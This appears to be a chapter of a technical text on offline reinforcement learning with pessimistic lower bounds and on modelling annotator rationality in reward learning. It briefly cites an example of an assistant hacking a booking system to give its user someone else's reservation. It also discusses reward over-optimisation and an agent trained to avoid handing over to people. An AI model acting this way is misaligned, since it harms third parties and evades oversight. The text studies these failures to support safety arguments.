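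$$\Big|\big(\hat r_h + \hat p_h \hat V_{h+1}\big)(s,a) - \big(r_h + p_h \hat V_{h+1}\big)(s,a)\Big| \le \Gamma_h(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s, a \text{ and } h,$$

where $r_h$ and $p_h$ are the true rewards and probabilities, and $p_h \hat V_{h+1}$ is short for the expected value of the next state. At the last step, subtracting $\Gamma$ brings the estimate down to the truth or below it. At each earlier step, the value of the next state is already no higher than the truth, so the same argument applies again. The starting value is then a floor under the average total reward that the policy will really earn. If the penalties satisfy the condition with probability $1-\xi$, the floor holds with at least that probability.

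The penalty has to be large enough for all actions at once, because the learner searches for the action with the highest estimate after the penalty is subtracted. If the penalty is large enough for only 99% of actions, the policy may pick one where it is too small. Clipping negative estimates to 0 also assumes that rewards are never negative. If a deleted database scores −100 and nobody has rescaled the rewards, the clipped estimate is no longer a lower bound.

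Jin and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one, $\pi^*$. Under the same condition,

$$\text{shortfall} \le 2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

which is twice the total penalty that the best policy would incur along its own path. If the best policy takes ten steps with an average penalty of 0.05 each, the shortfall is at most 1, out of a possible total of 10. Actions off that path don't enter the sum, so it doesn't matter how badly the record covers them.

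When rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, they gave an explicit penalty that satisfies the condition. It includes a factor of $c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\xi)}$, where $K$ is the number of recorded runs and $c$ is a constant whose value the theorem doesn't give. If the record covers the best policy well, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, and no method can do much better in the worst case. But a developer who uses a neural network and sets the size of the penalty by trial and error has no proof that the floor holds.

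The guarantee is also empty if the record doesn't include what the best policy does. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results that measure this with a concentrability coefficient, roughly the largest ratio of how often a target policy does something to how often the record contains it. If the policy takes an action in half of its steps and that action appears in 0.5% of the recorded steps, the ratio is 100, and the learner needs far more data. If the record never contains something the policy does, the ratio is infinite, and no method can reliably improve on the existing policy without further assumptions.

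### Why optimism can do as well

Pessimism is not the only rule with a good worst case. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied one-step choices among $k$ actions, using rules that pick the action with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average result of action $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of trials. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic, and zero makes it neutral. They proved that every such rule, with $\alpha$ within a suitable range, has the smallest possible worst-case shortfall, up to a logarithmic factor. The worst case depends on the action with the fewest trials. It might be the best action or a terrible one, and no rule can tell which from the data.

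The rules do differ on particular problems. Pessimism does well if the record covers at least one good action thoroughly, while optimism does well if the record covers all the bad actions thoroughly, because it then picks a better action that is untried. In simulations with two actions, each rule was better on half of the problems. Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule is close to the best on every problem, since any rule that does well on one problem does arbitrarily worse than some other rule on another.

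With more actions, the pessimistic rule usually has a better guarantee than the optimistic one. If there are ten actions and the record covers a random five of them very well, this happens at least 99.6% of the time. If we judge each shortfall relative to how hard it is to estimate the value of the best action, the pessimistic rule is also optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the optimistic and neutral rules can be arbitrarily worse. This agrees with the guarantee of Jin and colleagues, which is strong only where the record covers the best policy.

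These comparisons concern which action to choose. A safety argument also needs a lower bound on how good the result will be, and the pessimistic rule picks the action with the highest lower bound. That choice can still be too cautious. If the data come from a system that nearly always made poor decisions, a pessimistic learner will keep making them, even though its lower bound on their value is correct.

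### When the penalty turns into a bonus

Many developers measure a neural network's uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks' estimates tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to vary more where data are scarce, so a developer can get a pessimistic value by subtracting the standard deviation of the estimates from their average.

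There are two ways to train such an ensemble. With independent targets, each network learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, and the developer subtracts the standard deviation only at the end. With a shared target, the developer combines the networks' estimates into one pessimistic value at every update and trains all of them towards it. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found that sharing can make the final estimate optimistic, even though it looks more cautious because it applies pessimism at every step. Sharing was the more common choice at the time.

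Let $e$ be the part of a network's predictions that comes from its random starting weights, and let $B$ be the operation that carries values back along the recorded steps. $B$ is a discounted sum whose weights depend on how the network generalises from one situation to another. After many updates, the two penalties are

$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(B\,e)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[e^2\big]},$$

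where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over networks. Independent training carries the errors back first and measures their spread afterwards. A spread can't be negative. Shared training measures the spread first and then carries it back, and some of the weights in $B$ may be negative, because lowering a network's value for one situation can raise its value for another.

For example, suppose an estimate depends on two situations with weights of 1 and −0.8, and the networks' predictions for them have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5. The shared penalty is $0.2 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = -0.2$. Subtracting it raises the estimate by 0.2 instead of lowering it. If the two errors are unrelated, the independent penalty is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + (0.8 \times 0.5)^2}$, or about 0.45.

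Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum derived these formulas for infinitely wide networks, and the same formulas hold for linear models. To see how often the sign changes, they generated 1,000 small random problems with linear models, each with five runs of five steps, and discarded those in which the updates might diverge. In 221 of the rest, or at least 22%, the shared penalty was a bonus for at least one recorded situation. The states, actions and rewards were drawn at random, so this figure doesn't predict how often the fault would occur in a real system, but it does show that counterexamples are easy to find among random problems of this kind.

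Their fix, an algorithm called MSG, uses independent targets and differs from the shared-target versions by only two lines of code. They tested it on mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot earns a reward only on reaching the goal. On the two largest mazes, MSG scored about 73 and 71, compared with 40 and 48 for the best earlier method, while ensembles with shared targets failed completely. On simpler walking and running tasks, an ensemble of four networks that shared its lowest estimate did as well as MSG. With 64 networks, the shared-estimate method did significantly worse on 7 of 12 data sets, while MSG's performance stayed the same.

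Independent targets guarantee only that the penalty is never negative. This keeps the estimate no higher than the ensemble's average, but that average may itself be too high. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG sometimes needed an extra term favouring recorded actions, especially when the record contained only expert behaviour. Networks trained without examples of bad actions have little basis for predicting their value. They may all be wrong in the same direction, in which case the penalty fails the condition for a true floor.

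### When a better model breaks the policy

Another approach is to learn a model of the environment from the recorded data and train the policy in it. The model's errors build up over long simulations, so developers usually start from a recorded state, simulate only a few steps, and subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. The standard explanation is that the penalty stops the policy from exploiting the model's errors. If that were the whole explanation, a perfect model would need no penalty and would give the best results.

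Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the environment's true dynamics and left everything else alone. The penalties fell to zero, as they should, and on most tasks the policies collapsed. The cause was a second error that the penalties had been hiding:

1. Each simulation starts from a recorded state and stops after $k$ steps.
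2. Some states are reachable on the last step but never earlier, whatever the policy does. Sims, Lu and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.
3. The learner updates its value for a state only when a simulation continues from it. No simulation continues from an edge-of-reach state, so its value remains whatever the network happened to guess.
4. The learner uses that guess as the target when it updates the state before, and the error spreads backwards from there.
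5. The policy moves towards states with high values, so it seeks out the edge-of-reach states with the most inflated guesses.

In a simple example, the recorded states are positions 0 to 10 on a line, each step moves one place, and simulations last five steps. Position 15 is reachable only on the fifth step. If the network estimates the value of position 15 at 1,000, then with a discount of 0.99 the learner will value position 14 at 990 and position 10 at about 951, even if there is no reward anywhere on the line. A perfect model of the line would not correct this, because no simulation continues from position 15.

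In one set of experiments, the estimated values passed 10 billion, although the simulated rewards were below 10 per step and close to the real ones. Values that large would be correct only if each step earned about 100 million. In a simple two-dimensional environment, Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states the learner sampled, and this eliminated the problem.

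The penalties had worked because edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the recorded data, where models also tend to be uncertain. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL, which deals with those states directly. It trains an ensemble of value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates as the target. The estimates differ most for states whose values have never been updated, so using the lowest counteracts the inflated ones. The table compares RAVL with MOBILE, a leading method that penalises model uncertainty, on D4RL, a standard collection of data sets. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" data from many stages of training, and "medium-expert" data from a partly trained policy and an expert.

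| Task and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
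| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The second column of scores applies to any method that penalises only model uncertainty, because all such methods are identical when the penalty is zero. Five of the nine scores fell below 20, but the half-cheetah scores mostly held up, so the collapse depends on the task. RAVL's scores held up on every task, although Sims and colleagues retuned one of its settings for the true dynamics.

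RAVL uses a shared target, which Ghasemipour and colleagues warn against. Its success doesn't contradict their result, which is only that a shared target can produce a bonus. But nobody has proved that RAVL's estimates are lower bounds, so a safety argument that relied on them would need to check them against measured results.

The collapse matters for safety arguments because developers expect their models to improve. A developer might argue that the penalty covers the model's errors and that a more accurate model can only reduce the risk. The second claim assumes monotone risk, and that assumption was false in these experiments.

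### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

A pessimistic learner can also behave well for reasons unrelated to the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard data sets with zeros, random numbers, or the same rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms. On the hopper task, in which a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, agents trained on the wrong rewards often did better than the policy that had produced the data, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

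Pessimism explains half of this. The learner gives very low values to anything outside the record, so it favours actions that keep it inside the record for a long time. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it is given while never leaving the record. Even with the reward's sign reversed, the learner can value collecting bad rewards indefinitely above leaving the record.

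The other half is how people collect data. Recording stops when the hopper falls, so the long recordings are mostly of good hopping. For the wrong-reward experiments, Li and colleagues also removed the final moment of each fall from the hopper data, so falling took a learner outside the data and it had to stay upright to remain within them. Simple imitation doesn't ensure this, because a learner can copy a recorded action at every step and still reach a situation the data don't cover.

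The effect disappeared where the data lacked this bias. The half-cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs, and agents trained on them with the wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Agents with the wrong rewards also did worse than agents with the true reward when the data came from many different policies, because they could then behave in many ways that the data covered. Varied data, usually an advantage, can therefore make a learner more sensitive to mistakes in the reward.

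Developers can use the survival instinct deliberately. If the training data cover only safe states, and at least one safe policy can stay within those states, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will very probably visit only safe states. Li and colleagues tested this on safety tasks by deleting every recorded step that incurred a safety cost and then training ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised methods, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle, where safety costs stayed higher.

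The same mechanism can also produce behaviour the user doesn't want. Suppose a coding agent's log stops whenever the agent hands over to a person. Pessimistic training assigns a low value to actions that lead to situations missing from the data, so the trained agent may avoid handing over even if the reward for it is correct. Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward won't produce the right behaviour when the data are biased against what the user wants.

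A developer who says that an agent is safe because its reward penalises harm should therefore test that explanation. Li and colleagues suggest training the same algorithm on zero, random and reversed rewards, and comparing the worst result with the best achievable one. They measure the data's helpful bias as

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - J_{\text{worst}},\, 0\}},$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best achievable return and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If the best is 100 and the worst is 90, the measure is 10. If the worst is 20, it is 1.25. A high value means that the safety comes largely from the data, and the argument then has to explain why future data will have the same bias. A more direct variant is to remove only the penalty for harm and retrain. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, the penalty was not what made it safe.

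### Learning without pessimism

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether offline learners need explicit pessimism at all. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, they train a policy to do well on average over many plausible models of the environment. The policy can use what has happened so far in a run to adapt its behaviour to whichever model fits.

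A slot machine with two levers illustrates the difference between a pessimistic learner and an adaptive one. The record covers only the first lever, which pays out half the time. The pessimistic learner is heavily penalised for choices the record doesn't cover, so it never pulls the second. Suppose the adaptive learner plays 100 rounds, tries the second lever ten times and then settles on the better one. If the second lever pays out 10% of the time, it loses about 4 payouts by experimenting. If the second lever pays out 90% of the time, it collects about 90 payouts while the pessimistic learner collects 50. Pessimism is over-cautious here, though it would be right if a single pull of an unknown lever could cause a disaster.

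Without a penalty, Ni and colleagues needed another way to control overestimation, and they found one in long simulations. After $H$ simulated steps, the learner's target is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q,$$

where $Q$ is its guess about the value of everything after the simulation ends. That guess is where the edge-of-reach error enters. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the guess has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64, and 0.006 after 512. A long simulation therefore relies mostly on simulated rewards, which are more trustworthy than the guess as long as the model is accurate.

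The NEUBAY algorithm uses 100 models and stops a simulation when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Simulations often ran for 64 to 512 steps. Stopping earlier made the results much worse, even though it seems more cautious because the learner relies less on its models. On twelve D4RL walking and running data sets, the average score was 80.1 with the standard threshold. It fell to 45.1 with a threshold that 1% of the recorded data exceeds, and to 22.5 with one that 10% exceeds. The shorter simulations relied more on the learner's guess about later rewards, and severe overestimation returned.

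NEUBAY set new best average scores on 7 of 33 data sets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. Averaged over each benchmark, it was still behind the best pessimistic method that learns a model:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method with a model |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 data sets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
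| Ant mazes (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY did best where theory suggests it should. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality data sets and 5 of 7 medium-quality data sets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality data sets with narrow coverage. Adding a small penalty barely changed the D4RL average, while a large one cut it from 80.1 to 57.4. But a penalty nearly doubled the score on one hopper data set, from 54.2 to 105.8. So whether pessimism or averaging works better depends on the data, and neither is a safe default for performance.

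Ni and colleagues chose NEUBAY's settings by testing policies in the true environment, as is common in this field. A developer who can't run such tests may get worse results. Ni and colleagues suggest choosing settings using the learned models instead, citing 2025 work by Fellows and colleagues.

The true return can fall below an average over plausible models, so in a safety argument that average has the same weakness as the average of a committee's theories. Ni and colleagues say that developers can restore the penalties in safety-critical settings. That may protect the agent from unknown actions, but the developer would still have to show that the penalties are large enough to give a true lower bound on the return.

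### Checking a pessimistic learner

Before training, a developer should check what the data cover. Steier recommends estimating coverage and withholding deployment where it is poor. Data with poor coverage may still be enough to estimate a range for the value of an existing policy, even if they can't support a new one. The developer should check coverage again after training, because the new policy may reach situations that the old one avoided.

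Simple checks on the value estimates can reveal faults. If the reward per step is at most 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, no policy can be worth more than $10/(1-0.99) = 1{,}000$, so any higher estimate is wrong. A developer can also check whether a penalty has become a bonus by training the same ensemble with the pessimism turned off and comparing the two sets of values for the same policy. Wherever the pessimistic value is clearly higher, the penalty has the wrong sign.

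The next test is whether the policy still performs well when the model improves. The developer trains on models of increasing accuracy, keeping simulation length and all other settings fixed, and measures the real return each time. Where a simulator provides the true dynamics, the last model should be the simulator itself. Where none exists, the developer can treat one learned model as the real environment, generate a record from it, and then give the learner that same model. If returns fall as accuracy rises, the penalty was hiding another fault. That fault needs its own remedy before anyone relies on the policy, because a routine model update could expose it.

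Finally, the developer should run the policy that the learner chose in a setting where failures do no harm, and compare its measured returns with the claimed floor. Testing the old policy instead would provide little evidence about the new one, because the record covers the old policy well and the learner didn't select it for its high estimate. The comparison also needs enough runs. Suppose the claimed floor is 50, the measured average is 46, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 30. After 100 runs, the standard error is 3, so the gap could easily be chance. After 900 runs, the standard error is 1, and the same gap would be strong evidence that the floor is false.

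As with uncertainty sets, repeating the whole procedure on many records tests the claimed confidence. At 95% confidence, a valid method would produce four or more false floors in 20 independent records less than 2% of the time. If the measured returns are far above the floor, the developer should retrain with smaller penalties and compare the real returns. Higher returns would mean the original penalties were too cautious, but the new policy needs its own floor and test.

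## Assuming the worst about people

Even a pessimistic learner needs a reward, and for AI assistants much of it comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. But annotators get tired, miss things and disagree, so the developer has to assume how closely their choices match their preferences. Developers make similar assumptions about people when they build systems that plan for uncertain preferences or robots that predict where a pedestrian will step next.

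### How much a choice reveals

The usual assumption is the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. A person facing options with rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots$ picks option $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{b r_i}}{\sum_j e^{b r_j}},$$

where $b$ measures rationality. At $b = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $b$ grows the person picks the best option more and more reliably. With two options, only $b$ times the difference in reward matters.

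Assuming a low $b$ sounds cautious, because it means trusting people's choices less. Suppose a developer thinks A is equally likely to be better or worse than B by 2, and then sees one person choose A. The probability that A is better rises to 88% at $b = 1$, but only to 55% at $b = 0.1$. The lower value does make the developer more cautious.

Suppose many people face the same choice and 90% pick A. Under the model, $b$ times the reward gap must equal $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The inferred gap is therefore 2.2 at $b = 1$. At $b = 0.1$ it is 22, because such erratic people would agree this often only if the difference were large. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same relationship in reverse. Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every gap, so annotators who were right about a pair 90% of the time would be right only 75% of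 the time.

A tenfold larger gap is harmless if the system only has to rank A and B, but it matters when the developer weighs the gap against something on a fixed scale. If A is the more popular answer but carries a security risk that the developer penalises by 10 points, the system picks B at $b = 1$ and A at $b = 0.1$. A developer who lowered $b$ as a precaution would have made the security penalty too small to stop the system from picking A.

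*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the assumed $b$ is wrong. In simulated grid worlds, a system chose among 1,000 possible rewards after seeing demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. One version assumed $b = 1$. Another first estimated $b$ by asking the simulated person for feedback on four known rewards, five times each. When the person was very erratic, the version that estimated $b$ did much better than the one that assumed it, and nearly as well as one given the true value.

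Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating $b$ does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone slips and picks an option whose reward is lower by 2. Under the true reward, the model gives that choice a probability of 12% at $b = 1$ but only 0.005% at $b = 5$, so a single slip almost rules out the true reward at $b = 5$. If the person never slips, the true reward stays among the best-fitting ones at any $b$. They therefore advise erring toward a lower $b$.

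That advice has an exception when the system chooses which questions to ask. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons ($b = 10$) and poor at demonstrations ($b = 0.1$). A system that assumed $b = 1$ for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were and learned less, largely because it chose its questions badly. A study with seven people had similar results. Estimating $b$ helped when people gave demonstrations through a deliberately slippery control, made little difference for comparisons, and helped especially when the system could choose between the two.

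### When mistakes are not random

The noisy-choice model treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated short-sighted, over-optimistic and loss-averse people by altering the Bellman equation used for their planning. They then measured how much probability a system assigned to the true reward after observing these simulated people act in small random MDPs. A system that treated the bias as noise could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

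In one of their examples, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is more than four steps away. A system that assumes noisy rationality infers that the near reward is worth almost as much as the far one. Seeing the person repeat the choice strengthens this error. Lowering $b$ makes the system update more slowly, but still in the wrong direction.

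A system can also learn less from perfectly rational people than from biased ones. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible preferences about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they preferred, so the system learned only 0.004 nats about their preferences out of a possible 1.39. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on their preference, and a system that knew they were short-sighted learned 0.70 nats. So an analyst can't bound the error in a learned reward by checking only perfectly rational people and random ones. A system that knew the type of bias often did better than one that used the noisy-choice model, even when it had the strength of the bias wrong.

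A small error in a model of people can cause a large error in the reward inferred from their actions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins by proving that, for any set of recorded actions in a task with continuous actions, there is a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. Such a human is unlikely, because the proof changes their behaviour only at the exact actions in the record.

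To exclude such cases, they assumed that behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise can't make it more attractive again. The average squared error in the reward's parameters is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour, and $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds. With $c = 0.5$ and $D = 0.01$, the squared error averages at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. Halving that limit requires a quarter of the divergence.

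A reviewer would need a value for $c$, and nobody has measured one for annotators. The theorem also bounds the error without proving that every improvement in the assumed model reduces it. The error did shrink in experiments by Hong and colleagues, who recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. Most of the players misjudged gravity, and the error in the inferred landing site fell as the assumed model moved in stages from near-perfect play towards an imitation of them. But a reward model for language has to learn much more than one unknown landing site.

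Skalse and Abate (2024) are less hopeful. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they found that very mild errors in the model of human behaviour can produce very large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that none of the three main models of behaviour, including noisy choice, is robust to small perturbations. These results are compatible with the bound, since Hong and colleagues also found huge errors until they assumed log-concavity. The safety argument therefore depends on log-concavity, which fails in some simple navigation tasks.

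Noisy choice is still a better default than perfect rationality, which is not robust to any misspecification, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The noisy-choice model also supplies information that behaviour alone may not. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning a task and whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero. In general, their behaviour shows which action they prefer in each situation, but not how much worse the other actions are, which a penalty for harm depends on.

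### Differences that nobody notices

A common refinement gives each annotator a separate $b$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this still keeps each annotator's $b$ fixed across contexts, though the same person may be reliable about tone and bad at spotting a flaw in a long program. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, lets $b$ vary between comparisons, depending on how much attention the important difference gets. Because choices reveal only $b$ times the gap, an even split could mean that the answers are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that hardly anyone noticed.

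No pessimistic value of $b$ helps here, because if annotators split evenly, the inferred gap is zero at every positive $b$. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives an example in which the votes would be even more misleading. A user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and approves.

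More votes are a poor substitute for attention. To decide which of two answers is better with at most a 5% chance of error, a developer needs at least

$$\frac{3.24}{(b\Delta)^2}$$

votes, where $\Delta$ is the true gap. For a gap of 1, that is at least 4 votes at $b = 1$, 324 at $b = 0.1$ and 32,400 at $b = 0.01$.

Uneven attention can also lead a reward model to rank the wrong answer first. In a case based on Xing's example, A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The last figure is higher because C's flaw is obvious only next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but a reward model that gives each answer one score ranks B first, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

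Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation formed cycles that no set of scores could reproduce. Chance would produce 2.5% on average. Uneven attention would explain the excess, but so would pooling the votes of people with different tastes and questions.

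If $b$ varies, a developer can try to estimate it for each vote. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on questions designed to trigger known biases, using simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A second model judged how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and the choices it rated as likely biased got a lower $b$.

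| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Fixed $b$ of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or a random $b$ | about 1.7% |
| $b$ set for each choice | 67.6% |

The middle row follows from the noisy-choice formula. When 75% of annotators prefer the wrong answer, the inferred gap is $-\ln 3 / b$, which is −1.1 at $b = 1$ and −11 at $b = 0.1$. The sign is wrong at every fixed value of $b$, and assuming people are noisier (a lower $b$) makes the wrong preference look stronger.

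Setting $b$ for each choice works only where the judge can detect the bias. Results improved by over 80 percentage points for all 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. A safety argument that uses this method therefore relies on an assumption about the judge instead of one about the annotators, and the judge may miss the same biases they do. A developer can check both the judge and the annotators by planting known flaws, as with tests that may miss problems.

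### The zero-point problem

A system can keep several plausible rewards and choose the option with the best worst case under those rewards. Dragan recommends keeping this uncertainty because it protects against accidental patterns in the feedback, which can, for example, lead a reward model to favor emojis. She adds that it does not help with systematically biased feedback.

The worst case has a difficulty of its own. Under the noisy-choice model, adding the same number to every option's reward leaves every choice probability unchanged, so choices reveal only differences. The worst case, however, compares reward levels across hypotheses. Suppose there are two hypotheses about what a user wants:

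| | Option A | Option B | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0 | 2 | |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 | B |
| Hypothesis 2 with 10 added | 10 | 12 | |
| Worst case with the new figures | 3 | 1 | A |

Adding 10 reversed the decision, even though it changed nobody's preferences and no data could show whether adding it was right. The worst case for both options now comes from hypothesis 1, so hypothesis 2 no longer has any influence. Averaging avoids this problem because adding 10 to one of two equally likely hypotheses raises both options' averages by 5.

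To make the worst case meaningful, the developer has to choose a reference point and measure every hypothesis from there. That choice often settles the decision. If A is the reference, A is worth 0 under both hypotheses and B is worth −2 or 2, so the cautious choice is A. Making B the reference changes the cautious choice to B. The cautious choice is always the reference option unless another option is better under every hypothesis. A developer who makes "do nothing" the reference has therefore built in a preference for doing nothing.

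The choice of units also matters, because it can turn an assumption about how noisy people's choices are into a decision about whose preferences count. If the zero point is the average of the two options, A and B tie, each with a worst case of −1. But if the developer decides that people were half as rational as first assumed under hypothesis 2, the gap between the options under that hypothesis doubles, A's worst case drops to −2, and B wins.

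One alternative is to measure regret, the loss compared with the best option under each hypothesis. Adding a constant doesn't affect it. Here both options have a maximum regret of 2, which correctly reflects that the evidence is balanced and that the system should ask the user. Regret still depends on the units, though. The only comparison that depends on neither the zero point nor the units is between two options where one is better under every hypothesis.

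### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied worst-case planning to rewards that a designer writes by hand. Their designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward on maps of grass and dirt and forgets that the robot might one day meet lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it. Theirs instead reasons as follows:

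1. The designer picked her reward by the noisy-choice rule, favouring rewards that produce good behaviour on the test maps.
2. The test maps contained no lava, so rewards that differ only in how they treat lava would have produced the same behaviour there.
3. Her choice therefore says nothing about lava, and it might be harmless or disastrous.
4. The robot samples rewards consistent with her choice and takes the path whose worst case is best.

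In simulations on new maps that were 5% lava, the robot entered lava much less often than the literal one, even when none of its sensor readings identified lava. It did worse when the written reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target before the robot did any reasoning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the zero-point problem and tried three reference points: the starting position, the average behaviour on the test maps, and a measure of all the reward available. The average behaviour worked best. They suspect this was because the new maps resembled the old ones, so the robot could usually find a familiar route. A very uncertain robot stays where it is if the starting position is the reference. The cautious planners in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also stayed close to the start.

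Another choice was whether to take the worst case once for a whole path or separately at each step. Suppose one sampled reward gives lava −5 and ice +1, and another gives lava +1 and ice −5. A path that crosses both has a worst case of −4 if a single sample must apply to the whole path, and −10 if each step can use a different one. The per-step method was substantially more robust in the researchers' tests. They think it made up for having few samples, since no single sample has to penalize every hazard. As with rectangular uncertainty sets, some of the combinations it allows may be impossible.

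The method bounds harm only if some sampled reward rates whatever the robot meets at least as low as the true reward does. If the robot can describe terrain only by its colour, there may be no sampled reward that treats lava correctly. The method can also be over-cautious, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the solution to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

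### Ensembles of reward models

For language models, developers usually get their range of plausible rewards by training several reward models on the same comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways to combine them. The first takes the lowest score. The second subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

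$$\bar R - \lambda \times \text{variance of the scores}.$$

They trained five small reward models from different random starts and used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to stand in for human judgement. In one version they flipped 25% of the preference labels, to roughly match how often human annotators disagree. With best-of-N sampling and up to 12,500 candidate answers, both cautious rules avoided over-optimisation, but the plain average over-optimised when the labels were noisy. The cautious rules improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

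Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it with no noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the weight had to be twenty times larger, which reduced quality.

The argument for using the lowest score is that it can't be too high if at least one member of the ensemble doesn't overrate the answer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives the same justification. But the members may all be wrong in the same direction, as in ensembles of value networks. Flipped labels are random errors, which can affect each member differently. If annotators consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, all five members will learn the same preference, and a rule that penalises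 disagreement won't correct it.

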